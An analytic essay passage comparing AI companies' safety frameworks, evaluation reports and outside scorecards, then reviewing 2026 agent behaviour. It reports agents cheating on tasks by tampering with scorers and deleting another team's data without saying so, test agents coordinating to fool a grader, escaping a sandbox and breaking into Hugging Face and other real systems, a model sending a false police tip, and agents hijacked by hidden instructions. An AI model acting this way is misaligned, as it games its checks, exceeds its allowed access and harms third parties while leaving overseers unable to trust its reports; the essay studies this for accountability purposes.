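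The argument about competitors has some force. If a pause by one lab delays dangerous AI by only a few days, as the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's six-week pause, a promise to pause alone may set the lab back a lot and protect the public very little. But the wording of the condition matters. Promising to pause if rivals do gives them a reason to join in, while reserving the right to relax safeguards if a rival does lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. Once two labs have relaxed their safeguards, a third can cite both as justification.

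When the companies made the pledges, no model was near the thresholds, so keeping them required almost no sacrifice. The companies weakened them as models got closer and keeping them might soon have required a real one. The original promises are therefore weaker evidence of care than they once seemed, for all four companies. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that a lab may hold back even when its policy doesn't force it to, but nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had gone ahead.

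### Evidence or good writing

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has long followed AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims. Typically, a company reported strong results on tests of dangerous knowledge and then concluded that the model was not dangerous, without explaining why or what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI judged that it was still below the danger threshold. He also thought that the companies were underestimating their models' abilities by not trying hard enough to draw them out, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell how serious this problem was.

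Companies have a fair reason to leave the test tasks out of their reports, but that reason doesn't explain why they can't say what score would worry them. The argument is that a good exam result doesn't make someone able to carry out an attack, and that a company can't publish everything it knows about the difference without helping attackers.

A better reply is that companies have since changed their approach to biology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have treated some models as possibly dangerous and added safeguards, so they no longer need to argue that high scores are harmless. They need to show instead that the safeguards work, and Stein-Perlman's complaint applies to Meta again. Meta gives the refusal rates and concludes that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower", but doesn't explain why a 98% refusal rate is enough when, say, 90% would not be.

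Meta's case on cybersecurity comes closer to what he wanted. In the framework, Meta says it would rate a model "high" if it completed even one realistic attack on a corporate network without setting off an alarm. Muse Spark completed none. Readers can see what would have changed the rating and can disagree with that standard. But they can't tell whether Meta chose it before seeing the results, because Meta published the framework on the day of the launch. That doubt won't apply to later models unless Meta changes the standard again.

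A more basic objection is that judging labs by these documents rewards good writing rather than good practice. A company can hire people who know what reviewers look for, and Meta could afford to. A lab that does careful work but describes it badly would look worse than a careless lab that writes well. On this view, Meta's improvement in 2026 might mostly reflect better documents.

This is partly true, but the Muse Spark report is poor publicity in several places. It disclosed that the model took a harmful action in 47.7% of staged conflicts, while two rival models never did, and that it was easier to manipulate with hidden instructions than all three rival models. A company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to publish those results. Publishing a report also lets people check a company's claims later. In April Meta said it was working to reduce harmful actions in staged conflicts,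 and three months later its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave a rate of 1.1%. That could be a real improvement in the model's behaviour, or Meta may have trained the model on situations too similar to the public test. Testing the model on new scenarios that neither it nor Meta had seen would help to show which explanation is right.

The same report shows how hard such progress can be to follow. It lists the April model as giving in to attackers 25.2% of the time, but a test with the same name produced a figure of 44.6% in April. The scorecard does not explain the difference. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5%, a large improvement on either figure, but comparing that score only with the 44.6% would overstate the improvement.

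Meta also raised its own model's risk rating when the evidence of risk grew. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, and Meta decided it could no longer rule out "high" risk in cybersecurity before safeguards. The finding was inconvenient because Meta was about to let outside developers build on the model for the first time. Meta released the model with extra protections.

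Meta has kept publishing safety reports, but its timing is less consistent. In June it issued a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for a version of Muse Spark that reasons at greater length. When it released Muse Wonder in October, it provided a model card and said that a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon", according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta again could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk without safeguards. In its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner" with each frontier release but sets no deadline, so customers may have to decide whether to trust its most capable model before they can read the evidence.

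## Scorecards that grade companies on safety

Few people have time to read several labs' frameworks and safety reports, so many rely on scorecards, in which an outside body grades companies on a common list of safety criteria. Most scorecards end in a ranking, which is the part that news reports repeat. The ranking is also the least reliable part, because companies next to each other in it often have nearly the same score.

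### How the scorecards work

The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute first published in late 2024. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute divides these into 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find safety flaws. It produces the grades in four steps:

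1. Staff collect public material about each company, including model cards, research papers, policies and news reports. They also send each company a survey about things it rarely publishes, such as its whistleblowing rules and its own internal use of its models.
2. They arrange the evidence by indicator and give it to a panel of outside experts, seven of them in 2026.
3. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that he or she knows well. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
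4. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains.

The last step gives every domain the same weight, so a company's plans for preventing human extinction count as much as its record on privacy, watermarks and other present-day matters. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

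SaferAI, a French nonprofit, now grades only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well, and 100% on one it could hardly cover better. A firm promise ("we will") earns more than a vague one ("we may consider"). The criteria have different weights, but they fall into four groups that count equally.

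The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately set a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It may be fairer to compare them with 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can point to the sentence it disputes. The Emirati company G42's third-place score of 24% calls for particular caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework, as the study discloses.

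AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticised the labs' evaluation reports. He scored seven companies on what they were doing about extreme risks, and gave the most weight to risk assessment (27%) and to preparing for models that scheme against their developers (21%). The overall scores in July 2025 included 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta and 3% for xAI (AI Lab Watch, 2025). Meta scored 1% on risk assessment, and about 85% of its total came from a single category, which covered publishing safety research and helping outside researchers.

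In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) told readers that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When one reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant, which is a fair question about any of these scorecards. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover Meta's new models or new framework.

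Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose about their models, including the data and computing power behind them. Meta's Llama 2 scored highest in the first edition, in October 2023, with 54 out of 100. That autumn, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored the safety policies that companies had sent to the British government. It gave Meta 48%, taking off marks mainly for how the company secured its model weights and prevented misuse. Meta's open releases probably lowered this score but raised its score on the transparency index.

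### What the Index found

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
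| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

Meta was the only company whose score rose. It received an F in the first edition in 2024, a D in July 2025, another D in December and a D+ in July 2026. The review panel changed slightly between editions, with seven, six, eight and seven members respectively. Two reviewers left and one joined between the last two editions.

The letters can exaggerate a change. The institute gives a C+ only to companies with at least 2.3 points, so OpenAI dropped a grade by losing 0.03 points while Google DeepMind kept its grade after losing more than twice as much. (One passage in the full report still gives OpenAI a C+ for 2.28, but by the institute's own scale the C in the table is right.)

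The existential safety grades are described in a similarly confusing way. The Future of Life Institute says on its website and in the full report that no company exceeds a C- in that domain, which is true but wrongly suggests that at least one company earned a C-. The highest grade in the full report's table is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F.

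The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition on 3 June 2026, and that edition was still the latest on its home page at the start of December. The grades therefore reflect Meta's April framework and its report on Muse Spark, but not Muse Wonder, Anthropic's delay to pretraining or anything else from the second half of the year.

### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

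The order of the companies ranked fourth to eighth in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scorecard meant very little, because their scores were all within 0.19 points of each other. xAI was fourth and Meta sixth, 0.07 points apart. If all eight reviewers had graded every domain and one of them had marked Meta a full letter higher throughout, Meta's score would have risen by 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13, and it would have been fourth. In practice, reviewers graded only some domains. The institute required at least three reviewers for each domain, and with only three, the same change by one reviewer would have moved the score by 0.33.

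The gap above that group was much more solid. Google DeepMind, in third place, was 0.91 points ahead of xAI. Under the same assumption, it would have stayed ahead even if seven of the eight reviewers had marked xAI a full letter higher.

The published grades for each domain show where xAI's small lead came from.

| Domain | Meta, December | Meta, July | xAI, December | xAI, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
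| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

Converting the December letter grades back into numbers gives Meta and xAI the same total, 5.3, so xAI's 0.07-point lead came from fractions that the letters don't show. xAI scored higher than Meta in only one domain, information sharing. Without that domain, Meta would have averaged at least 1.12 and xAI at most 1.00, and Meta would already have ranked fourth.

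One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. In December xAI had answered it and Meta hadn't. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, full marks instead of none on that one would add 4.3 ÷ 60, or 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. So Meta might have drawn level with xAI by answering the survey. In 2026 Meta answered it, and xAI failed to for the first time since the first edition.

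By July Meta was 0.67 points ahead of xAI, a swing of 0.74. Meta's gain of 0.22 accounts for 30% of that swing, and xAI's fall for the other 70%. Meta would still have been fourth if it had stayed at 1.10 while the others fell, or if it had risen to 1.32 while the others stayed where they were.

Meta's gain partly reflected real changes at the company. Its grade for safety frameworks rose after it published the new framework in April, and the reviewers noted that it had done more internal and external testing. They also thought Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leaders. Its grade fell for current harms, a domain to which the institute had just added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

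It is harder to tell how much of the fall in xAI's score came from xAI becoming less careful. The reviewers described "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, but DeepSeek's score fell further, and the scores of the top three hardly moved. The panel may have become harsher towards companies that disclose little, in which case xAI could have lost points without becoming less careful.

Someone who cares only about catastrophe might look only at the half of the Index that covers risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. On those domains in July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still take the first three places and Meta is still fourth. xAI probably moves up from seventh to fifth, because Z.ai and Alibaba failed in two of the three domains. Meta's fourth place therefore doesn't depend on the domains that matter least to the AI safety community, though it is well behind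 third.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Two scorecards that measure the same thing well should rank companies in roughly the same order. Five companies appear in both the December 2025 Index and SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. TIME reported their SaferAI scores as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI.

| Company | Rank in the Index | Rank with SaferAI | Difference, squared |
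|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is a standard way to compare two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n companies it is 1 − 6 × (the sum of the squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7.

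This apparently good agreement could be due to chance, because the comparison covers only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders for the second ranking, 14 (about 12%) would match the first at least this well. All of the agreement also comes from the top two companies. For Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta alone, the correlation is −0.5, so the rankings tend to conflict on the companies whose order is in doubt.

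Investors have had the same trouble with ratings of corporate sustainability. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that the correlation between two agencies' scores averaged only 0.54. They traced the disagreement to differences in which subjects the agencies cover (scope), what evidence they use to judge the same subject (measurement) and how much importance they attach to it (weight). Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. Five AI companies are too few to repeat this calculation reliably, but all three differences seem to affect Meta's rank.

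The scorecards differ most obviously in scope. SaferAI reads only each company's safety framework, whereas frameworks are one of six domains in the Index. Stelling and colleagues give this difference as the main reason Meta does better in their study than elsewhere. Changes in SaferAI's ratings support this explanation. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, and Semafor reported that Google DeepMind scored twice as much as Meta. By July 2025, Meta had published a framework and moved ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI later explained that it had stopped counting research papers and model cards because companies publish such different amounts.

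But scope can't fully explain the differences, because the scorecards also rate the frameworks themselves differently. The Index's reviewers assess frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators but assign their own grades. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, while SaferAI's study that month scored Meta's at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%.

The most likely reason is that the two scorecards measure different things. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains certain elements, not how good they are. It credited Meta for describing concrete threat scenarios and for its detailed plans to monitor models after release, and marked Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index's reviewers also liked Meta's threat scenarios, but they thought the company had set the trigger for adding safeguards too high. SaferAI's method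 doesn't assess whether a threshold is too high. Stelling and colleagues say a company could score well for defining thresholds even if those thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

A single topic can also decide a close ranking. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published detailed scores on SaferAI's criteria. Meta got 69% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a disaster might happen, and Google DeepMind got 25%. Risk modelling made up a tenth of the total, so it gave Meta an advantage of 4.4 points, and Meta finished two points ahead overall. Meta's score for risk modelling was only 41% in SaferAI's December study, probably because the scorers had become stricter, since Meta didn't replace its framework until the following April.

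The weights can also change the ranking when scores are this close. If SaferAI had given double weight to its criteria on risk treatment (the safeguards a company promises), Google would have beaten Meta by 21.6% to 21.0% in the December study. Neither order is more correct, since the two frameworks are about equally good by SaferAI's standard. Both are well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The scorecards also share material, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators, and for the July 2026 edition SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind them. For safety research, the Index builds on Stein-Perlman's records. If those records missed some of a company's work, both scorecards could have given the company too low a grade.

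### Whether the Index is unfair to open models

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected that the Index penalises open models. In a statement to Axios, it said that businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that it is dangerous to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

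Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which no company can guarantee once it has released the weights. Another covers watermarks, which are easier to strip from the output of a model that people run themselves. The reviewers' dislike of open release also extends beyond these two indicators. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to take frontier risks more seriously, "including a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". Companies earn credit on the Index for testing by independent experts before release, but no indicator covers the scrutiny that open weights allow afterwards.

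This can't explain most of Mistral's result, though. The two indicators are among nine in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the domains equally, and the indicators within each domain equally, moving from no marks to full marks on both would add 2 × 4.3 ÷ 54, or 0.16 points, raising Mistral's score from 0.33 to 0.49, which would still be an F. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both got a C- for current harms, the domain that contains these indicators, while Mistral got an F.

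Mistral could also improve without closing its models by publishing a whistleblowing policy, answering the survey and testing its models for dangerous abilities. Because it leaves safety controls to its customers, it has good reason to tell them which dangers it has tested for. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it promised to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that hadn't.

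### Grading what companies disclose

Google DeepMind made a broader complaint in 2025, telling TIME that the Index and SaferAI's ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". That is true, since neither organisation can see inside the company. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish enough about it.

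A lab can also score too high by making promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI's draft framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. By their account, Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and the final version left them out.

SaferAI replies to companies like Google that its criteria cover things a company ought to publish anyway. If a framework is vague, outsiders can't hold the company to it, whatever its staff do in private. This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but they are only partial evidence of how likely a lab is to cause a disaster. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

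The Index looks at conduct as well as documents. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though they considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable. They also criticised Anthropic, which ranked first, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called this the contradiction at the heart of the Index, but it is more a result of averaging, since a company can lead on transparency and still take part in something many people find appalling. In the same edition, Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B-, the best of the nine companies.

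### A panel of worried people

Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share the institute's concerns. They include Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun in 2019, and David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" when the July edition came out. The other scorecards don't balance this out. Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he was worried powerful AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

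The reviewers' shared outlook probably affects the level of the grades more than their order. If every reviewer thinks that nobody should build superintelligence yet, they will mark every lab's plans harshly, and the ranking will stay the same. A panel sceptical of existential risk might give most of the labs a B for existential safety on the same evidence. So the finding that all nine companies did badly depends heavily on the panel's beliefs, much more than the finding that Anthropic did better than Mistral does.

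Some indicators could also change the ranking. One measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which counts against a lab whose leaders honestly doubt them. Another measures whether the company has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. It seems unwise to grade companies on whether they support the grader's own campaign, even if the effect is small. With equal weights, this indicator and the one for answering the survey would together make up a thirtieth of the overall score.

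The panel's beliefs are also an advantage, because people who take catastrophic risk seriously are more likely to have thought about what a good plan to prevent it would contain. Publishing each reviewer's grades, even without names, would do more to answer the criticism than adding a few sceptics. Readers could then see whether leaving out any one reviewer changed the companies' ranking.

### Grades that are meant to change behaviour

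In a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that the Index is meant to counterbalance this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". SaferAI also hopes public grades will push companies to improve. Its founder, Siméon Campos, described the first ratings as a stopgap until governments do such assessments themselves, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

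A publisher with this aim benefits from attention, and a ranking gets more of it than a careful description does. The press narrows the message further. In December 2025 all five companies below the top three received an F for existential safety, but the headline in Fortune (2025) named only Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Most readers would not have learned that Z.ai and Alibaba also failed.

The pressure seems to work to some extent. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in the survey at first, and that more than half now answer it. "It shows that they care," he said. But filling in a survey takes little effort, and a careless lab with a good public relations department would do it too. On its website, the institute advises companies on how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of that advice is demanding, such as letting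 outside auditors check whether a company follows its framework, but a company that wants a better grade can start with the easy items.

As more companies respond to the grades, a higher score will be weaker evidence that a lab has become more careful. Meta's improvement in 2026 came partly from answering the survey, which took little effort, and partly from testing its models more thoroughly and publishing unflattering results, which took more. A very different mix of the two could have produced the same D+, which is a reason to look at the grades for each domain, and the evidence behind them, before drawing conclusions from the overall score.

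## Incidents and the behaviour of released models

Scorecards rely mostly on what companies write about themselves. Outsiders can also look at what a lab's models do, either by testing them or by studying incidents. A lab chooses how to train a model, what to check for and whether to release it, though it doesn't choose each action the model takes. A model's bad behaviour may therefore reflect badly on the lab, but it can be hard to tell how badly.

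### How often AI agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of many companies' models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each agent attempts 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan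 averages the cheating rates from the 25 scenarios and keeps its test material private to keep it out of training data.

| Model | Lab | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
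| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences between these rates may not be meaningful. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is close to Gemini 4 Neon's rate. Five repeats are also too few to catch rare behaviour reliably. If an agent cheats in some scenario one time in ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five runs show no cheating. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

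Google has models near both ends of the scale. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 points apart, while Neon and Grok 4.7 are 43 apart. Depending on which Google model they tested, someone could have concluded that the company was close to the leaders or that it was the worst of all. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and Google shipped four of them in 106 days in 2026, so haste is one possible explanation. Anthropic's results vary too. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. One model's score, including Grok 4.7's, is therefore weak evidence about the company that made it. Testing everything a lab currently sells and checking whether each model improves on the last would be more informative.

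The labs' ranking also depends on the hazard. Gray Swan tests how easily an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of being hijacked at least once in 15 attacks, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was hijacked 64.7% of the time and an Nvidia model 94.3%. Neither press account gives a result for Meta on cheating or hijacking.

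Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest because OpenAI's models take the top four places for honesty. Gray Swan has a written policy on such conflicts, and nothing suggests that anyone adjusted the results, but it would be good if a tester without these ties repeated the tests.

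A repeat might not produce the same order, because the wording of a task has a large effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles. The cheating rate was 33.0% with one set of instructions and 8.5% with a stricter set that listed forbidden shortcuts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four of the models, though, cheated more under the stricter instructions.

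Testers can also miss some of the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for it and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If two models both cheat 20% of the time, and a monitor catches 90% of one model's cheating and half of the other's, they will appear to cheat 18% and 10% of the time. A model that recognises tests, as Muse Spark often did, could also look better than it is.

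Even so, cheating seems to depend partly on things a lab controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, which earlier models had cheated on or reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This result suits Anthropic, which credits its checks on training tasks for its products' better behaviour. But comparing one model before and after training is a good way to isolate a cause, and the comparison suggests that a high cheating rate can be a sign of poor quality control.

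### Agents that broke into real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while labs were testing how well their models could hack. For these tests, labs switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks, and rely on an isolated environment, called a sandbox, to keep the attacks away from real targets.

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work alone, but Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental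 cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they were trying to steal the answers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the AI was its own.

OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents used the same internal package store, Artifactory, to communicate. In early July, agents compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat includes tighter limits on network access, monitoring of agents' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. It published the report on 26 August, with an outside investigation by METR.

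Anthropic then searched its own records. Among more than 141,000 test runs it found three incidents, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had instructions to attack a fictional company. When it couldn't find the target, it attacked a real website with the same name.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The code stole login details from that company.
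- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that it was in an account unconnected with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the tests. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

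UK AISI reported a separate problem on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges. The mistaken internet connection therefore can't fully explain the behaviour of Anthropic's models.

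A day later Meta became the third company to admit to such an incident, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a blunder by its evaluation partner.

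Anthropic disclosed further problems on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic flaw, getting at data behind a fee or an access token, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, notified each agency, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The receiving site marked the tip as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

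### Chatbots at Meta and xAI

Meta's best-known AI failure was a policy on how its chatbots could talk to children. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests unrepresentative but made some changes. In August Reuters obtained the company's internal rules for chatbots, which said it was acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It later said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

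xAI's chatbot, Grok, has failed in public several times. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to review such changes and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Eight weeks later another change to the instructions led Grok to praise Hitler. xAI apologised, and said that the faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI at first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and only later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

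### Incidents that outsiders never hear about

Anthropic has disclosed more of the agent incidents than Meta has, but that doesn't show it had more. Suppose one lab has 10 incidents and reports 80% of them, while another has 20 and reports 10%. The public sees 8 from the first lab and 2 from the second, so the lab with half as many incidents appears to have four times as many. To match the second lab's public count, the first would have to cut its reporting rate to 20%. This distortion, called disclosure bias, gives every lab a reason to report fewer incidents.

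A lab also has to find an incident before it can report it. Suppose the second lab detects only a fifth of its 20 incidents and reports half of those. The public still sees 2, but the lab never knew about 16 of the 18 it didn't report. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, so those incidents might well have stayed unknown if Anthropic hadn't searched. Its search still missed one, which was found only while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. A rule that punishes reported incidents but doesn't require labs to look for them would favour labs that don't look.

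Outsiders' catalogues have a similar bias. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 18 of its cases from evaluations of models that developers had shared with the evaluators. A developer that shares no models can't appear in that part of the list, however its models behave.

The timing of a disclosure affects how much credit a lab deserves for it. OpenAI spoke only after its victim had announced the attack, so it had less to gain from silence. Anthropic could have kept quiet more easily, so its disclosure is better evidence of openness, although OpenAI's admission had already made such incidents seem less unusual. Meta came last and could describe its incident as similar to the others. OpenAI's account may also be incomplete. According to The Next Web, the company asked Congress to require prompt notice of such incidents, and researchers later said its agents had used at least ten sites that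 the company had not disclosed.

It's therefore hard to compare Meta's one incident with Anthropic's four without knowing how many of its own test runs Meta examined. Incidents that a victim or the public would notice anyway, such as Grok's posts and the attack on Hugging Face, are easier to compare because their disclosure doesn't depend on the lab's honesty. Outside tests such as Gray Swan's also avoid the problem, since the tester publishes every result whether or not the lab likes it.

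### Lack of skill or lack of care

An incident caused by incompetence can look just like one caused by indifference. Observers can usually tell them apart by what the lab knew beforehand, how fast it acted once it knew, and whether the problem recurred after the lab said it had fixed it.

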